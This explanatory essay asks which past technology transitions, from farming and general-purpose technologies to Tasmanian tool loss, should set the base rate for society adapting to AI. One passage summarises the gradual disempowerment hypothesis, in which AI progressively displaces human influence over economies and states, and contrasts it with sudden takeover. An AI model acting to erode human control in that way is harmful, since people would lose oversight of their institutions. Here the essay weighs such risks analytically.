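# Which past technology transitions should set the base rate for adapting to AI?

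## What is a base rate for adapting to a technology?

Several times in history, people have rebuilt their economies around a new technology. Farming displaced foraging over thousands of years. Steam engines, electric power and computers each changed work and daily life within a few generations. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer that because societies adapted to these changes, they will probably adapt to AI too. This inference relies on a base rate, the share of past cases of some kind that had a given outcome. Its reliability depends on which cases are included and what counts as adapting.

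### The argument from past transitions

The inference is common in the press and in policy writing, though some writers make it more strongly than others. Schlott (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses history as a guide to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, whose headline ends "History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". In City AM's *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they've always been*, a columnist recalls telling a professor who expected AI to kill jobs that mass adoption of technology "always has turned out well for humanity". A writer in The Washington Times (2026) makes a milder version of the argument, granting that progress has regularly brought disparities of wealth and opportunity and expecting AI to do the same.

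None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. In full it goes roughly like this:

1. Farming, steam power, electricity and computers each transformed the societies that took them up.
2. In all or nearly all of these cases society adapted: after some disruption, people ended up better off than before.
3. AI is a technology of the same kind.
4. When nearly all past cases of a kind had some outcome, the next case will probably have it too.

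Conclusion: society will probably adapt to AI.

The "kind" most people have in mind is the general-purpose technology, which is used across most of an economy, keeps improving, and makes many further inventions possible. The usual examples are steam power, electricity and information technology, and *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) suggests that AI may be another.

The fullest case for grouping AI with these technologies is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet, and they reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They conclude from earlier technological revolutions that adoption is slow and uncertain, so they expect AI's transformative effects to arrive over decades.

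It would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to Narayanan and Kapoor, though. They expect AI to bring the ills that earlier technologies brought to capitalist societies, including inequality, and they put no probabilities on their predictions. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they base their case on a causal claim: benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, well after its development, and the gap gives individuals and institutions many chances to shape the result. They also warn there that the social effects of powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have been hard to predict. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) added that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. All this supports premise 3, that AI is a technology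 of the same kind, but it doesn't include the tally of how past transitions went that premise 2 needs.

People often use the argument against the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over economies, states and cultures step by step as AI replaces their participation. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the more familiar scenario of a sudden takeover. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and markets cannot run without human labour and thought. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and a firm that keeps humans in charge may lose out to one that does not. Losses in one area spread to the next, since economic power brings political influence, until people cannot "meaningfully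 command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that technological disruption has usually improved human welfare. They do not dispute this record, but they deny that it carries over to AI, because in every earlier case economies and states still needed people.

### Reference classes and survivors

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares with a new one. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use the example of an insurer who wants to know the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within twelve months. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so the insurer gathers records of past customers of similar age, weight and medical history and calculates what share died within a year. Those customers are the reference class, and the share is the base rate. If 12 out of 1,000 died, the insurer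 starts from 1.2 percent and adjusts it if something else about Alice gives a reason to.

Assembling the class involves a trade-off between how many cases it includes and how similar they are. No customer is identical to Alice in every respect, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her, and there are many ways to decide which differences to overlook. The trade-off is harsher with AI because there are so few candidates. No earlier technology matches AI in every respect, and a class of even five or six cases will include some that differ from it a great deal.

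Survivorship bias is the error of judging a process only by the cases that survived it. For example, averaging the returns of investment funds open today overstates how well funds perform, because many of the worst have closed. Histories of technology have a similar gap. According to *Time for a Change*, a National Academies essay on how innovations spread, a realistic history of innovation "would consist mostly of nonstarters". The familiar list of farming, steam, electricity and computers contains only technologies that took hold, and the people who compile it live in societies that survived the transitions.

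How much the missing cases matter depends on the question. It may do no harm to leave an invention that nobody took up out of a count of adaptations, because it disrupted nobody. Leaving out a society that broke down during a transition is much worse, because the inquiry is about such cases.

No list of past transitions can include one that killed everybody, because nobody would be left to compile it. Suppose that five past transitions had each carried a one-in-five chance of human extinction. Humanity would still have had about a one-in-three chance of surviving all five (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), and the survivors would count five successes out of five. Nothing suggests that farming or steam power was anywhere near that dangerous, but the evidence for this has to come from knowledge of how those transitions worked, because survivors would see the same unbroken record either way.

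### One case, many classes

The underlying difficulty is that any event has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and the frequencies in those classes can conflict. The English logician John Venn described this problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined statistics showing that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten tuberculosis patients. A doctor advising an Englishman with tuberculosis would have to decide which statistic to apply.

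In *The Theory of Probability*, Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who understood probabilities as long-run frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule works when one class is part of another, as fifty-year-old smokers are part of the class of fifty-year-olds. It gives no answer in Venn's example, where the two classes only partly overlap and nobody has figures for the overlap.

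The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem of choosing a reference class arises even if probabilities are not frequencies. Accounts of probability as logical support, physical tendency or degree of belief face versions of it too, at least if they are definite enough to guide reasoning. He proposed treating every probability as conditional from the start. On that view, a society has no unconditional probability of adapting, only a probability given that it faces a change of a certain description. This removes the puzzle of which figure is the true one, but Hájek conceded that someone who has to act must still pick a description.

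Roth and Tolbert give a definition adapted from Hájek's. Take a single case, an outcome F that either happens or does not, and two reference classes S₁ and S₂. The case belongs to both classes, and neither class lies wholly inside the other. The problem arises when

Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂),

that is, when the outcome is more frequent in one class than in the other.

They illustrate it with a philosophers' puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attend and only ten pay. Ten of the crowd are Scouts, and nine of those paid; three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout present. As a member of the crowd he has a 99 percent chance of having slipped in free. As a Canadian he has a 33 percent chance, and as a Scout 10 percent. (The numbers happen to give Alfred away. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one payer must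 be both, and only Alfred is both. He paid. It takes some thought about how the facts fit together to see this, and no choice among the three frequencies would have got there.)

AI raises the same difficulty. *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, asks whether the base rate should come from technological revolutions or from the emergence of a new, smarter species, which would be more like a transition in evolution. Other possible classes include new weapons and new sources of energy. We have no reason to expect the same share of good outcomes in every class. The class that seems most apt is technologies that can do most human mental work, but no transition to such a technology has been completed.

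Better statistics do help when there are thousands of individuals to predict, a problem that Roth and Tolbert separate from predicting just one. A hospital might have two models that estimate each patient's chance of readmission within twelve weeks. Both pass every check the staff have run, meaning that for each group they checked, the average prediction is close to the share of patients who returned. Yet for 400 patients, one model predicts 30 percent and the other 10. Those 400 are themselves a reference class, and the hospital can wait to see how many return. If 100 (25 percent) do, the lower prediction was far off, and the statisticians can correct that model and look for the next group on which the two disagree. Roth and Tolbert conclude that two equally well-supported models can never go on giving very different predictions for a large part of a population.

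They say the problem remains for a single person. The dispute over AI also concerns a single case, so an optimist who puts the chance of successful adaptation at 90 percent and a pessimist who puts it at 20 percent cannot observe 400 AI transitions to find out whose estimate was closer.

### Where forecasting from past cases works

Reference classes have a good record in some kinds of forecasting, and the reasons for that record help show where else the method is likely to work. In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the business strategy researcher Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways to forecast. The inside view bases a forecast on the plans and details of the case at hand, while the outside view sets those aside and uses the outcomes of similar cases.

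Their example came from Kahneman's own experience. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. The members estimated they would need 18 to 30 months. Then one of them, a curriculum expert, tried to recall how comparable teams had fared. About 40 percent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. The team continued anyway and took eight years. The expert had known about the other teams when he made his own optimistic estimate, but had not thought to use that knowledge.

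Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects that is broad enough to yield statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. The forecaster then works out how those projects' results were distributed and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg and two colleagues had already compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. They found that rail projects exceeded their forecast costs by about 45 percent on average and roads by about 20 percent.

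An early application, in 2004, was to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The line was estimated to cost £255 million, or £320 million with a contingency allowance. The record of earlier rail projects implied that the budget would have to be about £400 million, 57 percent above the base estimate, to keep the risk of an overrun to one in five.

Construction suits this method unusually well. Hundreds of projects had finished, and many of the same things drove their costs, such as ground conditions, design changes and the incentives of their promoters. The outcome was a simple ratio of final cost to forecast cost, and planners had recorded the forecast before anyone knew the result. A sceptic could test the method on the next batch of projects.

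Technology transitions meet these conditions badly. There have been few large ones. Farming spread over millennia and computing over decades, so we cannot assume that the same forces governed both. The computer transition is still under way, so its final outcome is unknown, and statisticians would call it a censored case. Nobody set a measure of success for the adoption of steam in advance. The LessWrong essay *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* grants that good forecasters start from a base rate and adjust it, but warns that the cases here are so few and so different that a forecaster's opinions about what has changed could easily overwhelm the base rate.

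Ignoring the historical record would repeat the curriculum team's mistake. However, Flyvbjerg could take his distribution directly from data on finished projects, while anyone who wants a comparable figure for technology transitions has to make several decisions before there is any data to use.

### Five choices behind the figure

Two writers can agree about what happened in a transition and still disagree about whether it was a success. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* judges the industrial revolution by its "ultimate results", a larger and richer population than ever before. The essay on LessWrong accepts the long-run benefit but says that most of the people immediately affected were worse off, citing the rise in British mortality in the mid-nineteenth century. The first account counts the industrial revolution as a success and the second as a failure, though almost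 no historical facts are in dispute. They differ on five choices that any base rate for transitions requires, most of which usually go unstated.

The first step is to decide which episodes belong in the class. This includes deciding whether writing belongs beside steam power, and whether to look for transitions that went badly as well as for famous technologies. The right class may also vary with the question. The forum post *But AI is different* treats past technologies as a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but a doubtful guide to whether it will automate all human mental labour.

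The base rate also depends on whether the unit of analysis is a person, a class, a nation or the whole species. Britain and humanity as a whole came through the mechanisation of weaving well, but a great many handloom weavers lost their livelihoods and never recovered them.

The outcome variable is the measure used to judge whether a case was a success. Income, lifespan, freedom and political influence don't always change together, so evidence about one can be weak evidence about another. Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which people keep considerable wealth and the economy grows quickly while their share in economic decisions shrinks. A long record of rising incomes would be weak evidence against that version, because incomes would rise under it too.

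A time window is the period over which results count. The LessWrong essay says the harmful phase of farming lasted about ten thousand years and that of industry closer to a hundred. Someone scoring steam power in 1850 would have had worse facts to work with than someone scoring it in 1950, and anyone scoring computers today has to decide whether it is too early to do so.

The last choice is how to count transitions. Steam power and the railway could count as two successes or one, since the railway ran on steam. Britain and Belgium both industrialised, but Belgium did so partly with British machines and mechanics. We must also decide whether farming, which changed the lives of nearly everyone born since, should count for exactly as much as the computer. Four successes would be fairly good evidence about a fifth if the transitions were unrelated. But each transition on the usual list began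 with the wealth, knowledge and institutions left by earlier ones, so the list is closer to four episodes in one connected history.

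## Which technologies count as general-purpose?

Economists have drawn up several lists of general-purpose technologies, the shortest with two entries and the longest with 24. One of these lists might be a starting point for a base rate for adapting to AI. But economists made them mostly to explain economic growth, so we need to know how they chose the technologies before using a list as a reference class.

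### From a theory of growth to a catalogue

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a paper that circulated in 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. They had noticed that whole eras of growth seemed to depend on a few technologies. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that the mechanism they proposed is a feedback loop. If engineers produce a better electric motor, factory owners invent new machines and ways of arranging production around it. Their inventions enlarge the market for motors, which gives the engineers a reason to improve the motors again.

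A technology usually counts as general-purpose if it is widely used, keeps improving and leads to further invention. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these criteria by comparing the light bulb with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. Nearly all work needs light, so the bulb raised productivity as it spread, but the direct gain stopped once every workplace had bulbs. The dynamo counts as general-purpose and the bulb does not, because the dynamo let manufacturers redesign their factories, which raised productivity again.

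Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar (2005), in *Economic Transformations*, took the idea back to prehistory. Their book explains how the West became rich, and they argue that technological revolutions have driven its growth over the past 10,000 years. Their catalogue has 24 entries:

| Technology | Date | Technology | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication of plants | 9000–8000 BC | Railway | Mid-19th century |
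| Domestication of animals | 8500–7500 BC | Iron steamship | Mid-19th century |
| Smelting of ore | 8000–7000 BC | Internal combustion engine | Late 19th century |
| Wheel | 4000–3000 BC | Electricity | Late 19th century |
| Writing | 3400–3200 BC | Motor vehicle | 20th century |
| Bronze | 2800 BC | Aeroplane | 20th century |
| Iron | 1200 BC | Mass production | 20th century |
| Water wheel | Early Middle Ages | Computer | 20th century |
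| Three-masted sailing ship | 15th century | Lean production | 20th century |
| Printing | 16th century | Internet | 20th century |
| Factory system | Late 18th century | Biotechnology | 20th century |
| Steam engine | Late 18th century | Nanotechnology | 21st century |

The dates are rough. Baily and colleagues, who reproduce 16 of the entries, date printing to the fifteenth century and electricity to the early twentieth. Three entries (the factory system, mass production and lean production) are ways of organising work. Nanotechnology was still largely a prospect in 2005.

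The entries also cluster towards the present, with a third dating from the twentieth or twenty-first century. Unger (2023) notes in *Ships, shipping, technological change and global economic growth, 1400-1800* that only two, printing and the three-masted ship, fall between the thirteenth century and the industrial revolution. A tally that weights each entry equally therefore draws heavily on recent experience.

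### Six characteristics and two definitions

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey later set out their tests more fully in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (2018), which lists six characteristics of a general-purpose technology. The first three concern complementarity, which here means that work on one technology makes others more valuable or opens the way to new ones.

1. It develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies. Engineers use computers to design better chips, and better chips make better computers.
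2. It enables many later inventions that would have been impossible or too expensive without it. Electricity enabled the computer, which enabled the internet.
3. Some of the inventions it enables transform the economy, and often politics and society too.
4. It has no close substitutes in most of its applications.
5. It has a wide array of applications. These may be many different uses, as with electricity, or a single use that most industries need, as with railways.
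6. It starts out crude and becomes more sophisticated.

They then reduce the list to two definitions. Both describe a technology, or a closely related group of them, that improves over time and leads to a series of further inventions. The narrower definition also requires "many uses" across most of the economy, while the broader one requires only that the technology be "widely used" there. The broader definition therefore includes technologies that do one thing for nearly everybody, such as the printing press, the three-masted ship, the railway, the motor vehicle and the aeroplane, which are the examples they give. The iron steamship presumably belongs with them. If so, the narrower definition would cut the catalogue from 24 entries to 18.

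Bekar and colleagues prefer the broader definition because they want to study how general-purpose technologies interact, and a strict definition tends to leave only one per era. They exclude principles such as calculus, which people use to develop many technologies but are not themselves methods of making anything.

Mokyr (2006), an economic historian who reviewed the original book, doubted that the boundary was in the right place. The catalogue includes the wheel and the ship but omits the pulley, the ball-bearing and the screw, even though almost every mechanical device can use a screw. He also thought ships and printing presses differed from electric power, because electricity is an input into making countless goods, whereas a press makes one kind of product that has many uses. He wondered, too, whether the factory system was a technique at all.

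Bekar and colleagues argue that the screw lacks the fourth characteristic because other devices can do each of its jobs well enough. They admit that other cases will remain uncertain. Technologies vary continuously from very specific to very general, so wherever economists draw the line, something will fall just short of it.

### Electricity and the three-masted ship

To decide whether a technology qualifies, Bekar and colleagues search its history for evidence of each characteristic. Electricity easily qualifies. Transmission networks, generating stations, and ways of driving generators with steam and water power developed alongside it. It was also crude for a long time. People had experimented with electricity and magnetism for at least 200 years before the telegraph.

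Electricity made it possible to rearrange the factory floor. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from a central shaft, and the machines that used the most power had to stand near it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, managers could place the machines in the order workers needed them. Together with better machine tools, this prepared the way for Ford's assembly line, which made the family car affordable for many more households. The car then helped to create the suburb. Electricity satisfies the third characteristic because it enabled these later innovations.

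Bekar and colleagues test for substitutes by imagining that electricity is gone and people must use the next best alternative. Semaphore and a fast postal service could replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the internet or the electron microscope. They suggest that the number of technologies lost is a rough measure of how general electricity has become.

Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject this characteristic. They say that almost any general-purpose technology has at least imperfect substitutes, and point out that gas and electricity companies competed hard for household customers in the 1930s. The disagreement is partly about which date to consider, since gas could replace electricity for heating a kitchen in 1935 but cannot run the computers people use today. A technology usually looks harder to replace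 after people have spent a century building things that depend on it, so this characteristic is easier to establish in hindsight.

The three-masted sailing ship is a less obvious entry on the list of general-purpose technologies, and some readers of the 2005 book objected to its inclusion. Unger describes how it combined older designs. In the fourteenth century, Mediterranean shipbuilders adapted the cog, a tubby northern vessel with one square sail. They gave it a smoother hull built around a frame and added a triangular sail near the stern. A third mast near the bow then made the ship easier to control.

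Builders knew the essentials of the new ships by 1400, but the ships could not yet compete with older types in many trades. Over the next two centuries, builders replaced the large sails with a greater number of small ones, which fewer sailors could handle. Ships with smaller crews could travel further.

Much of what the ship enabled had been technically possible before but unprofitable. Investors developed joint-stock companies and marine insurance to pay for long, risky voyages. A less predictable result came from Columbus's Atlantic crossing, when navigators found that the angle between their compass needles and true north kept changing. This puzzle was part of the background to William Gilbert's 1600 treatise on magnetism, which Bekar and colleagues regard as an early step towards the dynamo, so the ship helped to produce another technology in the catalogue.

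Nothing else could carry trade across oceans until the iron steamship. The ship also served as a warship, a means of sending messages and a vessel for exploration. (With so many uses, it might even pass the narrower definition, although Bekar and colleagues offer it as an example of the broader one.)

For the third characteristic, they cite the first truly global trade, the shift of Europe's economic centre from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic, and European colonialism in the Americas, Australia and parts of Africa and Asia. The same trade carried enslaved West Africans to the colonies. All these changes support calling the ship a general-purpose technology, because colonisation was certainly a transformation. A technology meets the third characteristic whether people gain or lose from it, so we can't infer from its place in the catalogue how well anyone adapted.

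### Shorter lists

Many economists recognise far fewer general-purpose technologies. Kishtainy compares AI with the usual three: steam, electricity and information technology. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) concentrate on electricity and information technology, which they call perhaps the two most important so far. They acknowledge that others often include steam and the internal combustion engine.

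In American data, electricity and information technology meet Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria to different degrees. Electricity spread more evenly, with manufacturing industries adopting it at about the same time. Information technology improved faster, with its price falling at least 100 times as fast as electricity's. Patents also surged more with information technology.

Jovanovic and Rousseau start each era in the year the technology reaches a one percent share in the median industry, ranked by use of that technology. Electricity reached one percent of horsepower in the median manufacturing industry in 1894, and information technology reached one percent of capital equipment in the median industry in 1971. They end the electrical era around 1930, when adoption levelled off. Bekar and colleagues call these dates somewhat arbitrary, since inventors kept producing new things that depended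 on electricity long after 1930.

Jovanovic and Rousseau also concede that most technologies have all three characteristics to some extent, so general-purpose technologies differ from the rest in degree. Their class is so small because they require a large impact. In the published version of their chapter, they define a general-purpose technology as a new method of producing and inventing "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact".

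The economist Vernon Ruttan produced a different list because he was studying how far military spending had shaped American technology. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) identifies six general-purpose technologies that this spending helped to develop: interchangeable parts and mass production, aircraft, nuclear energy, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and the space industries.

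The table below compares each list with the catalogue of 24 technologies. Information technology covers two catalogue entries, the computer and the internet. Baily and colleagues offer their 16 as examples, so they may not have meant to reject the rest.

| List | Entries kept from the 24 | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Baily and colleagues | 16 | Domestication of animals, smelting, wheel, bronze, iron steamship, aeroplane, biotechnology, nanotechnology |
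| The usual three | 4: steam engine, electricity, computer, internet | Everything before steam, internal combustion engine, all transport, all ways of organising work, biotechnology, nanotechnology |
| Jovanovic and Rousseau | 3: electricity, computer, internet | The same entries, and the steam engine |
| Ruttan | 4: mass production, aeroplane, computer, internet | Everything before the 20th century, motor vehicle, lean production, biotechnology, nanotechnology; adds nuclear energy and space industries |

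The familiar argument from farming, steam, electricity and computers matches none of these lists. It combines the usual three with farming, a prehistoric case, but omits writing, iron, printing and the three-masted ocean-going ship. There may be a good reason for that choice, but it isn't in the definitions. Anyone who includes farming because it changed society so thoroughly would have to explain why they exclude the three-masted ship.

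Only Ruttan counts nuclear energy as general-purpose. Including it would add a very different history to the class, in which two cities were bombed and governments have tried for decades to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

One disputed verdict also matters more on a short list. Changing one case from success to failure lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points on a list of two, but by about four on a list of 24. The longer list looks steadier, but it is steadier only if its entries are separate pieces of evidence.

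### Does the category hide more than it explains?

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. In a 2011 book that Bekar and colleagues quote at length, he argued that the number of uses a technology has is different from its importance. The cotton gin had large effects on the economy even though its only job was to separate cotton fibre from seed, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but changed very little.

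Field also questioned whether steam, electricity and information technology "share enough similarities" for their histories to form one category. He thought the concept had led economists into historical mistakes, such as treating the dynamo rather than the steam turbine as the critical invention in electric power.

Bekar and colleagues accept part of this. They say their earlier book put too much weight on the dynamo of 1867. They now regard electricity as a growing body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute current, in which no single device was decisive. The felt-tipped pen fails their test because it has close substitutes. They also never claimed that only general-purpose technologies have large effects.

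Their main defence is that all theories leave things out. An economist who studies competition groups very different firms into classes such as monopoly and oligopoly, and ignores most of what goes on inside each firm. This is reasonable if the classes help to answer the economist's question. They think the concept of a general-purpose technology is justified in the same way, because it helps economists to build better models of growth.

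That is a fair reply to Field, but it defends the category only for its original purpose. Someone forecasting whether society will adapt to AI needs a class of technologies that are alike in whatever determines how people fare, such as how quickly the change comes or whether workers can find other work. Steam and electricity could share all six characteristics and still differ in both respects. The lists also leave out Field's example of the cotton gin, which helped entrench slavery in the American South, a social effect as momentous as those of most technologies in the catalogue.

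The pattern of adoption can depend on what a technology does. Agrawal and colleagues observe that research on general-purpose technologies has concentrated on what they share, especially the cost of inventing new processes around them, rather than on how their benefits differ. They revisit data on internet use by 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Businesses in large cities were more likely to have complex internal systems, which take expertise to install. Those in smaller places were more likely to have email and web browsing, because cheap communication was worth more to them. A general theory about the cost of adoption would have predicted only the first result.

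### Tests from patents and job advertisements

Historical surveys of the kind that Bekar and colleagues carry out take a lot of research and judgement, so other economists have looked for statistical tests. One approach uses patents. A patent cites earlier patents, so a general-purpose invention should attract citations from many fields. The usual measure of generality is

G = 1 − Σ sⱼ²,

where sⱼ is the share of an invention's citations that come from field j. If all of them come from one field, G is 0. If they come equally from four fields, each share is 0.25, and G is 1 − 4 × 0.0625 = 0.75. Bronwyn Hall and Manuel Trajtenberg calculated generality and related measures in 2004, using three million American patents granted between 1967 and 1999, according to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation concerned with science and technology policy.

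Also in 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas applied this approach to electricity and concluded that it was not a general-purpose technology by the usual definitions. They examined citations made from 1976 to 2002 to patents that publicly traded companies held in the 1920s. Electrical patents scored lower on generality than those in other fields, notably chemicals. They also had fewer citations and went out of date sooner.

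This is hard to believe, because almost every industry and household in the developed world used electricity in that period, as Bekar and colleagues remark. They think the patent records missed most of its influence. One highly general invention in the data was an improved electric contact, which Moser and Nicholas treated as largely a chemical discovery because it relied on a silver-copper alloy. Inventors of televisions and computers did not usually cite electricity as a condition of their work, any more than they would have cited metal. Much of the reorganisation of factories around electric motors never produced a patent. The study also left out computers and communications, which are among electricity's largest applications, for lack of data.

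Bekar and colleagues argue that patents can show that a technology has some of the six characteristics, but not that it lacks them, because much of its influence may lie outside the patent record. For the same reason, patents can give only a minimum estimate of how many inventions the technology enabled. The logic is borrowed from the philosopher Karl Popper. Finding an angel would prove that angels exist, but failing to find one would not prove that there are none, because the searcher may have looked in the wrong place.

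Other studies have looked for electricity's effects on productivity, with mixed results. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) reports a clear effect on energy productivity in the broad branches of Swedish industry that used electricity for several purposes. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compares manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century. It reports no general boost from electric power, and gains that varied widely between countries.

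Ristuccia and Solomou took this as evidence against the theory. Bekar and colleagues reply that only some early models predicted a surge in productivity. In their later model, several general-purpose technologies are usually developing at once, and their effects often cancel out in national statistics.

Their reply keeps electricity in the class, but it also makes technologies easy to add and hard to remove. Bekar and colleagues grant that a technology's status is doubtful if nobody can find evidence for all six characteristics, but add that new evidence might always turn up. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) lists technologies that various researchers have called general-purpose, including control technologies, a technique for recombining DNA, carbon nanotubes and 3D printing. A forecaster who wants a larger sample can find one in this literature, but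 some of these technologies are recent and their long-run effects on society are unknown.

Anyone classifying a new technology also lacks the benefit of hindsight. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, tried to get around this by using online job advertisements. Firms that take up a technology need people who understand it, so advertisements can reveal its spread early. After checking their method against the patent-based ones, they found that machine learning and related data science technologies, taken as a cluster, were relatively likely to be general-purpose. The finding is evidence about how widely firms will use machine learning, which is useful to a manager choosing what to invest in, but it provides little evidence about what will happen to the people whose work changes.

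### Lasers, fuel cells and the edges of the class

Lasers are a borderline case that shows how the criteria for a general-purpose technology can affect a base rate. According to Bekar and colleagues, lasers meet all six criteria. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use them, and they made many new things possible. Yet they caused none of the economic disruption that most general-purpose technologies brought. Bekar and colleagues attribute this to lasers fitting into the existing structure of the economy, so that firms could use them without major reorganisation.

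A definition that requires a long-lasting effect on the whole economy would exclude lasers. Bekar and colleagues oppose such definitions because they want to learn when these technologies disrupt an economy and when they don't, which they can't do if the sample includes only the disruptive ones. But excluding lasers may make sense for a forecast about adapting to upheaval, because society had little to adapt to, and counting them as a success would make its record of adapting look better than it is.

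The kind of impact required for inclusion matters more. Unger treats having generated economic growth as one of the main features that distinguish a general-purpose technology. If we include only technologies that raised output, and then measure successful adaptation by output, the success rate will be close to 100 percent whatever happened in history. The six characteristics avoid this circularity because they don't mention growth. Lists of the most important technologies are more prone to it, because economists usually judge importance by output and productivity.

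Hydrogen fuel cells have many of the characteristics that could have made them general-purpose, but Bekar and colleagues report that engineers have not been able to make them efficient enough for wide use. Every definition requires a technology to spread, so fuel cells appear on none of the lists. Some growth theorists now include such failures in their models, where a promising technology may never spread because too few supporting inventions follow it.

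Leaving out fuel cells does little to distort a base rate of adaptation, but the rule that excludes them would also exclude a technology that a society adopted, suffered from and abandoned before it could spread. A technology that spreads gets a single line in the catalogue, regardless of how many of the societies that encountered it prospered or collapsed. Lipsey and colleagues didn't need to record those outcomes because they were explaining the growth of the West. A forecaster has to look for them elsewhere, starting with the societies that did badly.

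## Which failures and collapses belong in the class?

A list of famous technologies can leave out three kinds of bad outcome. Some technologies, such as the hydrogen fuel cell, never spread and so disrupted nobody. Societies that lost a useful technology, or that came to depend on one and then collapsed, need a closer look.

### How a society can lose a technology

The best-known example of loss is Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

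The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the Tasmanians had once made some of these things and forgotten how. Bone tools are the clearest case. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old. In layers 4,000 years old the ratio was one to 15, and from about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Warm clothing may have disappeared with them, since people probably used some of them to make it.

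His explanation is that the Tasmanians had too few people to learn from. Suppose that everyone learning a craft tries to copy its best practitioner. Most learners fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The best of a thousand net-makers will usually be better than the best of fifty, so a large group can lose something each time people copy and still improve on its previous average. In each round of learning, average skill z changes by

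Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy, and β measures how much learners vary. Skill declines when N is below e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is five times β, about 83 learners are enough to maintain the skill. If α is eight times β, as it might be for a harder craft, it takes about 1,670.

Henrich puts the number of Tasmanians learning any one craft at roughly 800. With these illustrative values, they would have kept the easier skill and lost the harder one. This broadly matches the archaeological record, in which Tasmanian stone tools improved a little while more complicated tools disappeared.

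Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians sensibly gave up things they didn't need. Henrich replies by comparing them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder place. The Fuegians hunted with bows, nets and barbed spears, and wore capes and leggings. They outnumbered the Tasmanians by at least two to one and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

The anthropologist Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, rejects this account. He says the model fits neither the Tasmanian evidence nor what is known of other hunter-gatherers, and that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their tasks. Learning a skill takes time, so people may stop learning it when they change how they get their food. Read (2012) found that data on fishing in Oceania don't support the model either. Read and Andersson, in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*,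 add that the model would work only with implausibly high levels of skill.

Even the list of losses is uncertain. Fish bones vanish from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which most Australian archaeologists take to mean that people stopped fishing. But one researcher has suggested that the bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. In that case the Tasmanians may never have fished, and fishing would be a technology that never spread there. Henrich accepts the possibility and says his argument doesn't depend on fishing.

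Who is right matters little for a base rate of adaptation, because neither side thinks the Tasmanians lost their tools by adopting a disruptive new technology. Tasmania is evidence about whether societies keep what they have learned. So are the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, where people apparently forgot how to build the seagoing canoes in which their ancestors must have arrived.

### Booms and busts among Europe's first farmers

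Farming is a better place to look for collapse after adoption. It is usually the first example of a successful transition, because farming populations grew enormously in the long run. According to Sean Downey, an ecological anthropologist quoted in EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe*, scientists had assumed that technology "buffers out those instabilities" that make animal populations surge and crash. In 2013, Downey and other members of a team led by the archaeologist Stephen Shennan tested this assumption.

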